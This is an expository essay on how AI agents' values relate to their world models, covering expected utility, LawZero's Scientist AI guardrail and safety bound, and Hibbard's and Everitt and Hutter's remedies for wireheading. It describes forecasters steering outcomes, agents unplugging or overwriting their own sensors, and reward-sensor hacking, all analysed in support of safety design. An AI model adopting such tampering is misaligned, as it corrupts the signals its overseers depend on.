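# How agents represent values in predictive world models

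## World models, outcomes and utilities

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses among actions. An agent that plans predicts the results of each available action, compares them, and takes the action with the best predicted results. The part of the agent that makes these predictions is usually called the world model. The standard for comparing results has many names (utility, reward, cost, goal, preference), and researchers disagree about which part of the agent should hold it.

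The practice of separating description of the world from evaluation of it is older than computing. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), a paper on how an agent's goals shape its picture of the world, traces the practice from David Hume's eighteenth-century distinction between facts and values, through economists' models of rational choice, to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The paper criticises the practice, arguing that modellers have simply assumed that description comes first and does not depend on evaluation.

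An agent's goal and its world model both matter in practice. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. But a drone with a friendly goal can still cause harm if its map is wrong. For example, if the map marks a highway as the delivery address, the drone will drop the pizza in traffic.

### What a world model predicts

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. Levine's version consists of an observation rule, which gives the probability of each possible observation in each state of the world, and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Once the agent settles on a way of acting, the two rules together assign a probability to every possible course of events, but they don't rank any course as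 better than another.

Many researchers use the term "world model" more broadly. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition. In model-based reinforcement learning, where agents plan with a learned model, the term usually covers a transition model coupled with a reward predictor. Others apply it to video generators that don't represent actions or rewards. *OpenWorldLib* (2026), which offers a shared codebase and a proposed definition, starts from the standard components of state transitions, observations and rewards. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, adds a model of which tasks the agent is likely to face.

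In much of the machine-learning literature, a world model contains something evaluative by definition, so an argument about whether it *should* can become an argument about the definition. The narrow sense, in which a world model only predicts, is more useful here because it leaves the question open. One can then add a reward predictor to a narrow world model and see what changes.

Every forecast also needs an outcome description, which is the set of words, variables or categories the agent uses to state a predicted result. For example, the agent might predict an arrival time and a battery level, or write a sentence about who got hurt. No model predicts everything. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models for robots and other physical agents, defines a world model as one that predicts how "task-relevant aspects" of the environment may evolve, so a person or a training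 process has to determine which aspects are relevant.

### From forecasts to choices

A utility is a number saying how good an outcome is for the purpose of choosing. The standard rule for combining utilities with forecasts is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives in this form:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Here A is an act, the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. For each act, the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds the results, then picks the act with the highest total. The world model supplies the probabilities, but the utilities have to come from another source or from something else the world model has learned.

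An agent that knows what each act will bring about can choose using only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, without numbers. Under uncertainty, a ranking is not enough. *Values*, an entry in a wiki on the theory of agents, gives an example in which going left changes nothing, while going right leads to either something good or something bad. Knowing that good is better than neutral and neutral is better than bad does not settle whether to go right. The agent also needs to know *how much* better the good outcome is and how much worse the bad one is.

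The encyclopedia's umbrella example illustrates the same point with numbers. The chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to walking dry without an umbrella, 5 to walking dry with one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent takes it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of the outcomes and the chance of rain stay the same. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the agent leaves it at home.

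The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter, but the zero point and unit are arbitrary, much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the agent's choice. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justifies representing preferences with such numbers. It shows that an agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if its preferences among lotteries over outcomes are complete (it can compare any two), transitive (there are no cycles), continuous (tiny changes in probability don't cause abrupt reversals) and independent (mixing the same third lottery into both sides changes nothing).

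The theorem implies only that consistent preferences have a numerical representation. It gives no reason to think that the agent stores a number anywhere, and it applies to consistent preferences of any kind. Philosophers have interpreted utility as pleasure, as strength of preference and as objective betterness, and the formula works equally well under each interpretation.

### A courier robot

A courier robot has to take a parcel across town. The fast route saves 5 minutes but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian. The slow route carries no such risk. Let each minute saved be worth 1 unit, and let an injury cost w units. With the slow route as the zero point:

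EU(fast) = 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × (5 − w) = 5 − w/1,000

EU(slow) = 0

The fast route wins only if w is below 5,000.

| | w = 1,000 | w = 5,000 | w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 4 | 0 | −5 |
| Slow route | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice | fast | tie | slow |

Two robots with the same map, sensors and forecasts can choose different routes if one has w = 1,000 and the other w = 10,000. The first treats an injury as equal to 1,000 minutes of saved time (16 hours and 40 minutes), and the second treats it as equal to 10,000 minutes (just under a week). More data about traffic or pedestrians wouldn't resolve this difference, because the robots already agree on those forecasts.

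Some people will object to putting injuries and minutes on one scale. They could make w infinite, so that no saving of time ever justifies an injury, but this gives the answer they want only if the slow route carries no risk of injury. If it carries a one in a billion chance, both routes score minus infinity and the rule can't rank them, even though one is a million times more dangerous than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) discusses challenges to the assumptions that no outcome has infinite value and that all outcomes are comparable, and describes rivals to expected utility that drop one or the other. Most engineered agents use finite numbers, so they have an exchange rate between injuries and minutes whether or not anyone thought about it.

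The other terms fit onto the same example. A scoring function is a rule, often hand-written, that turns an outcome description into a utility, a reward or a cost. Reward is the score an agent receives at each step during training or operation. If the fast trip takes 15 minutes and the slow one 20, a scoring function for the courier might give −1 for every minute on the road and −w for an injury. (This is the earlier scale shifted down by 20, so the choices come out the same.)

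A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward to be expected from a situation. The correct estimate is −15 − w/1,000 at the start of the fast route and −20 at the start of the slow route. With w = 1,000, the fast route's value is −16, which is better than the slow route's, but with w = 10,000 it is −25, which is worse. The word "value" is misleading here, because a value function is a forecast of scores and, like any forecast, can be wrong. A robot that learns only from its own trips has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no injury in its first 500 runs on the fast route. Its estimate for that route would then be −15, and it would prefer the fast route however large a w its designers had set, because the penalty had never been applied.

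### Where the evaluation can sit

The obvious place for the evaluation is w, a number outside the world model that a person can read and edit, but there are at least three other places it could be.

An agent's values can be built into a label that its world model predicts. Suppose the courier's world model skips injuries and minutes and outputs a single predicted reward for each route: 4 for the fast one and 0 for the slow one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes a model of roughly this kind for agents that do machine-learning work. The model predicts an action's reward before the action runs, and it learns from actions that the agents have already carried out. A single reward doesn't show how injuries were weighted. The 4 could come from an injury chance of 1 in 1,000 with w = 1,000, or from a chance of 1 in 10,000 with w = 10,000. A city council that wanted the robot to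 weigh injuries more heavily would have to rescore the past trips and retrain the model, because the model has no separate weight to edit. Evaluative labels can also be words, such as "good" or "harmful" applied to a predicted outcome.

The ambiguity extends beyond labels. The courier robot's sum includes only the product of the probability of harm and how bad the robot considers it, so someone who watches the robot take the shortcut can't tell whether it thinks harm is unlikely or gives harm little weight. More generally, Levine points out that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of world model and goal.

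For the same reason, the probabilities can contain hidden value judgments. A designer who wants caution but has no access to w could make the world model output an injury chance of 1 in 100 instead of the true 1 in 1,000. With w = 1,000, the fast route then scores 5 − 10 = −5, the same as if the forecast were accurate and w were 10,000. The robot behaves well, but its forecast is false, which matters if an insurer or a hospital wants to use it for something else.

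Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, has a more respectable way of putting preferences into probabilities. It gives the agent a second distribution, separate from the forecast, over what it would like to observe. This is called a prior preference. Levine shows that the utility of an observation can be translated into the logarithm of its probability under this distribution. If we count the courier's utilities in thousands to keep the figures readable, w = 1,000 corresponds to a prior preference of about 42 per cent for an early arrival, 42 per cent for an arrival at the slow route's time and 16 per cent for an early arrival with an injury. With w = 10,000, the injury's share drops to about 2 in 100,000. The forecast probability of an injury stays at 1 in 1,000 in both cases. Leaving aside an extra term in the theory for the value of gaining information, the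 robot takes the route whose predicted results are, on average, less surprising under the prior preference, and it makes the same choices as before.

Finally, the choice to record "injury" at all can itself be a value judgement. If the courier's world model describes outcomes only by arrival time and battery level, its forecasts may all be accurate, but the fast route wins for any w because no predicted outcome triggers the penalty. Decision theorists tend to avoid this problem by definition. According to the encyclopedia, most contemporary authors let consequences include any facts that matter to the decision-maker. Someone building a robot has to work out which facts those are and include them in the model. "Injury" is also a coarse category. It puts a bruised shin and a broken spine under the same w, and an engineer who splits it in two has made a judgement about what matters before assigning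 any scores.

### Attributed judgements and verdicts

A world model can also represent values as facts about people's judgements. An attributed judgement is a factual claim that some person or group judges an outcome good or bad. For example, "Most residents would call this harmful" is a claim about residents that a poll could check, and a good predictor of human affairs should get it right. A verdict, by contrast, is an evaluation that the agent itself uses when it chooses, like w in the courier's sum.

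A robot can hold the attributed judgement without the matching verdict. Two couriers might both predict, with 95 per cent confidence, that most residents would call the shortcut harmful. The first has w = 1,000 and gives no weight to what residents think, so it takes the shortcut. The second has a rule against any route that most residents would call harmful, so it goes the long way round. The attributed judgement affects the second robot's choice only because of this rule, which is the robot's verdict.

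One current research programme depends on this distinction. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on data that separate "someone claimed x" from x itself. LawZero, the organisation behind the design, gives the example "Red is the best color" in *The Case for Scientist AI*. The data would record this as something a speaker expressed. The resulting predictor could forecast whether an action violates a moral principle without any preference for following it. The system's designers make the value judgements separately, by marking certain outcomes as harmful and setting a limit on how probable those outcomes may become.

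Attributed judgements and verdicts are easy to confuse because they can look identical on the page. An output reading "harmful: 0.95" might be a forecast of what people would think, the quantity that stops the robot, or both. If a survey of residents could show the number to be mistaken, it is an attributed judgement. Whether it also works as a verdict depends on how the rest of the agent uses it.

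The distinction reflects what philosophers call the is-ought gap. Hume remarked that writers on morals move without explanation from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, and he asked how the second kind could follow from the first. Scholars disagree about whether he thought this step was impossible or only difficult. Qu argues in *Laying Down Hume's Law* that Hume meant to rule out every form of inference from "is" to "ought".

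Because of this gap, the courier can't derive w even from a perfect forecast that includes the exact share of residents who would object. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticizes current training methods on the same grounds, since data on which of two answers people chose don't establish which one they ought to have chosen. The paper argues that assuming people have a utility function and estimating it from the data doesn't close the gap, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment. Decision theory doesn't close the gap either, because it deals with whether an agent's attitudes fit together and sets aside which desires are appropriate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*.

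I would not read too much into this for engineering, one might say, since nobody has to *derive* w from anything.

A designer can stipulate an outcome's utility, but this doesn't close the gap between predicting outcomes and valuing them. The number is a premise the designer chose, and it still has to be represented somewhere in the agent.

There are five views on where an agent's values belong relative to its predictive world model. In the facts-only view, the predictor contains no values. In the fixed-scoring view, values are in a function, fixed in advance, that scores the predictor's output. Active inference represents values as predictions, in the form of prior preferences. In the value-learning view, the agent is uncertain about the values and has to learn them. In the fifth view, no world model can be free of values.

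The views are all consistent with the courier's arithmetic, but they differ on which component should hold w, whether people could still read and correct it there, and whether it should stay fixed while the agent learns. On the fifth view, the example is also set up wrongly, because two robots can have identical predictions and different values only if someone has already decided, for both of them, that "injury" is worth predicting.

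## The view that the predictor should hold only facts

On the facts-only view, the predictor contains no preferences among outcomes, and people supply the values separately. This is attractive in the courier's case because an insurer, a hospital and a delivery company could all use the same injury forecast and disagree openly about what to do with it.

LawZero designed such a predictor, called the Scientist AI, out of concern about how current language models learn. These models train on text that people wrote to persuade, sell or excuse themselves, and then on feedback that rewards pleasing answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that both kinds of training can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

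In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues break agency into three parts: the actions a system can take, its preferences among outcomes, and its intelligence. They want to keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. A classifier that only fits its data has no goal in their sense, but it has a preference if its designers double the weight on one class of answer.

### From "X" to "this source claimed X"

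The first step is contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that every record is something the system can safely take as true. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results stay as plain statements of fact. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the false statement "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a true record that Ptolemy wrote it. "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true record that someone said hello.

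The system treats the truth of a claim as a latent variable, something to infer from the evidence. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed x, a component called the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor must assign it a probability. Without this requirement, a model could do well by learning only what people tend to say.

Suppose the Predictor initially gives a 50 per cent probability that the courier's shortcut is safe, and then reads on the delivery company's website that it is. If the company calls 90 per cent of safe roads safe, but also 80 per cent of dangerous ones, the probability rises only to about 53 per cent. If the claim comes instead from a road inspector who calls 90 per cent of safe roads safe and only 10 per cent of dangerous ones, it rises to 90 per cent. A thousand copies of the company's page should add almost nothing,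 because the page can be copied whether or not the shortcut is safe. Fornasiere and colleagues give a similar example in which someone floods the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would become more likely to assert it, whereas in a contextualized dataset the extra posts would mainly add information about the people posting them.

This is a specification, and nobody has published a finished procedure for meeting it. It also assumes that a latent statement such as "the road is safe" will end up referring to the road rather than to what people usually say about the road. Bengio and colleagues expect this because one fact can explain many records at once. If a compound is toxic, that explains laboratory readings, hospital admissions and warnings in several languages. I find this convincing for toxicity, but much less so for subjects where nearly all the evidence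 is what people say. Bengio and colleagues treat these as premises to test, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for a fact or for what someone said.

### What the Predictor estimates

The Predictor takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability. LawZero's example is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the answer 0.05. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior:

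P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here P_0 is the prior, a starting distribution over causal models of the world that favours those with shorter descriptions. D_n is the contextualized dataset of n records. The posterior is the prior updated on the data. No computer could calculate it exactly at this scale, so the trained Predictor, Q, approximates it.

Bengio and colleagues call the posterior "honest" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, meaning that the answer depends on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on the answer's effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to run the experiment that would distinguish them.

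Some critics think this last feature makes the project unworkable. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that correlations alone can't identify causes, so a system that never acts can't learn how the world works. A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find: causes generally come before effects, and people are usually right when they use causal language. The post's author answered that the result would be an index of human knowledge and not a scientist.

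The objection is too strong as stated. Someone who has never run a drug trial can still learn from a thousand published trials, because the researchers who ran them intervened. The Scientist AI's dataset would include such records, and the code around the Predictor may search databases or run further computations. But the system can't choose the next experiment, and Bengio and colleagues simply require that the data become informative enough about the true causal structure as they accumulate. If nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish two causal explanations, the Predictor will stay undecided between them. This limits what the Predictor can discover, but it doesn't put values into it.

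### Training that ignores consequences

A forecaster whose answers influence the world can become accurate by changing the world to fit the answers. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Consequence-invariant training aims to remove any reward for this. It requires that the training objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep not depend on what happens after an answer is released.

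The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers by treating an answer as something set from outside, as in "if the system were to answer 0.7, how likely would the event be?" Records of what later happened can go into the dataset for a future training run, but they can't serve as rewards or penalties in the current one.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version. Take a relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin flip. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

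Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The exact posterior satisfies this condition. A half-trained network almost certainly won't, because its errors are lopsided. The requirement therefore applies to the training process, which must be as likely to produce an update as to produce the relabelled version of that update.

Their main example is a random walk. A marker sits on a whole number z and moves one step left or right at each tick. If the Predictor assigns a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 to a step right, that becomes the actual probability, so any prediction in this range is correct.

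Now consider a Predictor that announces 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above 5. Its forecasts are perfectly accurate. They also drag the marker towards 5, at an average of half a step per tick, so a marker that starts at 0 gets there in about 10 ticks. A second Predictor that announces 1/2 everywhere is just as accurate and steers nothing. *No test of accuracy can tell them apart.*

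Consequence invariance can. The example has a mirror symmetry that swaps left and right, so an invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

At z = 0 this condition requires an answer of 1/2, but the steering Predictor gives 3/4. At −3 and 3 an invariant Predictor must lean in opposite directions or not at all, but the steering Predictor leans right at both. The condition therefore rules out the steering Predictor and any other rule that pulls the marker from both sides towards a fixed point other than 0.

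A Predictor that pulls the marker back to 0 from both sides passes the test, because 0 is its own mirror image. A Predictor that pushes the marker away from 0 in both directions also passes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a target on the line of symmetry gets no protection. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries the query language can express, but they don't analyse this. Outside toy cases, a relabelling can't just swap an event for its opposite, because the rest of the world has to stay consistent. The paper's own case also depends on a uniform prior over what the Predictor might announce. I would want to see the condition applied to a less tidy example before relying on it.

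Another problem arises when several answers would each come true if announced. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct, so the system makes a decision about her company by choosing which one to give.

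In the Scientist AI, the Scaffold, which is ordinary program code surrounding the Predictor, selects which answer to release. Its criteria must be explicit and open to audit. One permitted criterion is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, which is itself a value judgment, though one that auditors can inspect.

Heitzig would take the choice away from the system by having it report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly those values that could result if people acted on some part of it, and the system reports the smallest such set. In his worked version of the founder's case, the chance of success is 0.4 if the system gives no information. The smallest set then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered points up to 0.40, and leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives 0.10 to 0.90. A person still has to choose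 between a pessimistic answer and a nearly uninformative one, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision", but they make that choice once, in advance, and the system can't change it to suit a particular case.

### Where the evaluation comes back

A neutral Predictor would estimate the yield of a poison recipe as readily as tomorrow's rainfall. So the design needs a guardrail, and the guardrail needs to know what to guard against. Designers name a harmful event H in ordinary language, such as "a pedestrian suffers an injury". Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision that people should make. They don't say how to make it, and they remark that an H able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. (Whether any H keeps its meaning under such pressure is a separate question.)

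Before releasing an answer q, the guardrail uses the Predictor to compare two worlds, one in which the Scaffold releases q and one in which it abstains:

Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, abstain))

Here, c is the deployment context, and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. If Δ is at least α, a threshold the designers chose, the Scaffold returns "noprediction".

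LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and the guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The example doesn't give the risk of abstaining, which the formula requires. The first two rows below use two different baselines for that risk, and the others show how the scale behaves, with α set at 0.5.

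| Risk if the Scaffold abstains | Risk if it releases | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 6.06 | withhold |
| 29% | 30% | 0.05 | release |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | withhold |
| 30% | 46% | 0.69 | withhold |

The guardrail can release or withhold an answer with a 30 per cent risk, because it counts only the risk the answer adds. That seems sensible for information anybody could find elsewhere. The last two rows are stranger, because the answers get the same score even though one adds a single expected harm per million releases and the other adds about 160,000. If α were raised to 1, the guardrail would release both.

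A designer who used expected harm instead of log-odds would treat these increases in risk very differently. The formula therefore contains a judgement about which increases matter, before anyone has chosen H or α. The paper also clips probabilities very close to 0 or 1 to avoid infinite values. If the designers clip at 1 in 100,000, the increase in the third row disappears.

The rule also has no term for benefits, so it leaves out the courier's 5 minutes and would leave out a cure for a disease. Bengio and colleagues assume a setting in which withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. A fixed α is simple to audit, but it expresses how much one outcome matters relative to another less precisely than the courier's w does.

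Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of H by 0.05, well below α, and these increases added together, a baseline risk of 0.1 per cent would rise to about 13 per cent. The design therefore has a second threshold, A_safe, which limits the increase in risk over the whole deployment. How to divide that limit among individual answers is left for later work.

The strongest argument for the arrangement is that people can see all of this. H is a sentence, α and A_safe are numbers, and a regulator could ask for them. By contrast, the model in the courier example that predicts a single reward has already mixed injuries and minutes together.

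The choice of H can still affect what the Predictor learns. Bengio and colleagues write that this choice affects only the guardrail and their analysis, but they also require training to give a minimum weight to the queries the guardrail will make, and H determines those queries. Unlike doubling the weight on one class of *answer*, this leaves the ideal probabilities unchanged, but with limited computing power it affects where the Predictor is accurate. If a city later expands an H that covered only injuries to include noise, nobody has to relabel any data, but the Predictor may have learned much less about noise.

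### The safety bound

A guardrail built from the Predictor fails if the Predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, defined as one whose guarded deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. Their central result is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors are defined by grouping all possible Predictors into bands by their overall distance from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

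The proof is short because it assumes its main condition, that a finite C_bad exists. The argument that C_bad is *small* relies on consequence invariance. If no training signal depends on the effects of answers, training does not directly select for dangerous Predictors. The argument that R_shell is small relies on serious harm requiring coordination. Another assumption is that the honest posterior, behind its own guardrail, stays within A_safe. Otherwise a perfectly trained Predictor would count as dangerous.

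The paper illustrates the coordination argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severe harm to 100 users requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 conversation turns per user, and that 1 per cent of Predictors would make any given error. If the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that would make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

That extreme figure comes almost entirely from assuming that errors are independent. A neural network uses the same weights for every query, so one flaw can cause many errors. If 1 per cent of Predictors treat flattery as harmless, and that flaw alone produces all 10,000 mistakes, then 1 per cent of Predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues state that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also concede in an appendix that dangerous Predictors can become much more common if harmful errors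 lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises. I think the case for the bound depends less on the algebra than on how often trained networks make such correlated errors, which is an empirical question.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft, raises a different objection, this one to *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), an earlier paper by Bengio and collaborators. That paper's bound on the probability of harm holds only if the true theory of the world is among the theories the system considers. The draft argues that checking this condition would mean checking that the world model is adequate, which is most of what one would want the guarantee to establish.

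The 2026 theorem moves the problem to the honest posterior without solving it, because it measures danger by that posterior's estimates rather than by what would really happen. According to the paper, the theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. A Predictor could match its target exactly and still miss a danger that the data never revealed.

Another objection in the draft is that nothing in the Predictor stops someone from building an agent around it. The draft supports this with a quotation about how easily deployment code can add goals, but nearly the same words in Fornasiere and colleagues' overview describe ordinary language models. The objection holds without the quotation, because Bengio and colleagues say that a system containing the Predictor may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't. Their theorem doesn't cover the safety of such systems or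 deliberate misuse.

The July 2026 paper consists of arguments and proofs, and lists empirical validation as future work. In practice, researchers can't directly compute either factor in the bound. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. No results from a trained Predictor seem to have appeared by early October.

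### Is "this is harmful" a question of fact?

Harm is an obvious test case for the facts-only view. Fornasiere and colleagues want the guardrail to answer questions such as "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" But contextualization turns "this is harmful" into "this source said it was harmful", which is an attributed judgement. The Predictor has to estimate the probability of harm from many such records.

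If the designers spell out what they mean by "harm", the predictor can hold only facts without much difficulty. "A pedestrian will suffer a broken bone" is true or false whatever anyone thinks of broken bones, and hospital records can help check it. A forecast of what most residents would call harmful is also factual. In both cases the designers make the value judgement themselves when they decide that broken bones or residents' objections should stop the robot.

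The bare question "Is this harmful?" is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualizing the sentence "torture is wrong" needs no theory of ethics, because everyone can agree that a given person said it. That works for recording who said what, but it doesn't settle how to treat the latent variable. If the pipeline marks the sentence as a claim about the world, the Explainer has to include "torture is wrong" among its explanations and the Predictor has to give it a probability. If the pipeline treats the sentence as a preference, like "Red is the best color", the Predictor can report only who holds it. Someone has to decide which treatment "harmful" gets, and philosophers have not agreed.

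Suppose the pipeline takes the first course and the Predictor returns 0.97 for "torture is wrong". For a toxic compound, measurements tie the latent statement to something other than what people say. No instrument measures wrongness, and under the rules of contextualization, only measurements, computations and proofs count as direct facts. The evidence would consist of what people have said and done, so the 0.97 would probably reflect which moral claims best explain human speech and behaviour. This may be useful to know, but it isn't a finding that torture is wrong. The authors accept that the system isn't guaranteed to converge on moral truth, and they limit their accuracy claims to statements with determinate truth values.

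A partial remedy for vagueness is to let the Predictor spread its probability over several readings of H. Suppose H is just "harm", and the Predictor assigns 60 per cent to the reading "physical injury", 30 per cent to a reading that adds serious distress, and 10 per cent to one that also adds lost income. If an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm on the first reading, 5 per cent on the second and 40 per cent on the third, the combined estimate is about 5.6 per cent, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the least likely reading.

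The guardrail would be more cautious here than one that considered only injuries, which may be what the designers wanted. But the weights of 60, 30 and 10 come from how people use the word "harm", and they don't establish whether a robot should avoid costing someone a day's pay. A designer who thinks it should can include lost income in H and get the full 40 per cent.

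## The view that a fixed function should score the model's predictions

On the fixed-scoring view, an agent learns its world model from experience, but people write the scoring function in advance and training doesn't change it. A courier robot, for example, needs a score for every outcome it might bring about so that it can choose a route, whereas a guardrail only has to block bad answers. Engineers had long done something similar for agents with a pre-programmed world model, such as chess programs. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed this approach for agents that have to learn their model, mainly to stop them from fooling their own sensors.

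### Why an agent might deceive its own sensors

Suppose the courier robot loses w whenever its bump sensor registers a collision with a pedestrian. With w = 10,000, the fast route scores −5 if the sensor is working and 5 if the robot unplugs it first. Unplugging the sensor is the best available action under this scoring rule, even though it doesn't make any pedestrian safer.

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave a general version of the problem, which Hibbard recounts. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its sensor readings with any others. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and arrive through the sensors. An agent that believes with probability p that the box exists can expect a reward of at least p per step from trying to use it. If the agent would average 0.875 without using the box when it exists, its expected reward from not using it is at most 0.875p + (1 −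 p). Trying to use the box therefore has the higher expected reward once p passes 8/9, or about 89 per cent, and the agent can become more certain than that by exploring its surroundings.

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps. First, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history h of actions and observations:

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) ρ(q)

Here q is a candidate program for the environment, P(h | q) is the probability that this program would have produced the history, and ρ(q) is a prior that favours shorter programs. The agent adopts the program with the highest product, which Hibbard calls q0. It then scores the states of that model:

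u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q0) × u_q0(h, z)

The sum runs over z, the possible histories of the model's internal states. If the courier robot's model gives a 30 per cent chance that the robot has just hit someone, the robot incurs 30 per cent of the penalty, regardless of the bump sensor's reading. The reading is now only evidence about the injury, and according to the robot's model, an unplugged sensor provides no evidence.

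One of Hibbard's two worked examples is small enough to check by hand. The environment contains a variable s that is either true or false. Every fourth step, s takes a new random value, and otherwise it stays the same. At each step the agent guesses the next value of s and earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent can also overwrite its own view of s with anything it chooses.

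An agent that watches s without overwriting its observations guesses right on three steps and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting its observations, it loses track of s and averages 0.5. But if the rule instead gives the agent 1 when its guess matches its *observation* of s, the agent can overwrite each observation to match the guess it has just made and score 1 every time.

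| What the guess must match | Watching honestly | Overwriting the view |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The modelled variable s | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard's rule removes the reward for self-deception, but it penalises self-deception only when the agent loses knowledge that it needs for its score. Once the agent has learned the four-step rhythm, it can look at s right after each random change and overwrite its view for the other three steps without losing anything. Hibbard notes that in the extreme case of a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything.

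### The two formulas side by side

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the difference to a single choice of action. "Wireheading" is their word for tampering with the source of one's own reward. An agent that maximises reward ranks actions by

V_RL(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

and an agent that maximises utility ranks them by expected utility, here in Everitt and Hutter's notation:

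V_u(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s)

B(s | a) is the agent's probability of ending up in state s after action a, and B(r | s) is its probability of observing reward r in that state. The first sum runs over states and rewards, and the second runs only over states.

Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose it expects to win 60 per cent of its games by playing properly and to lose the rest. Both formulas then give 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose it could instead spend the game hacking its reward sensor, so that the sensor reports a win while the program loses on the board. This plan scores 1 on the first formula and −1 on the second. The second formula doesn't include the reward r, so corrupting r doesn't raise the plan's score. Everitt and Hutter compare the reward maximiser to a person who would enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which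 provides pleasant delusions and cuts its user off from the real world, and the utility maximiser to a person who would refuse.

But someone has to write u. Everitt and Hutter count this as the main drawback, for two reasons. Goals such as making people happy are vague, and the function has to take the agent's internal states as input, which may be unreadable if the model is a neural network. (Their own proposal has the agent learn u from rewards, which belongs to a different view.)

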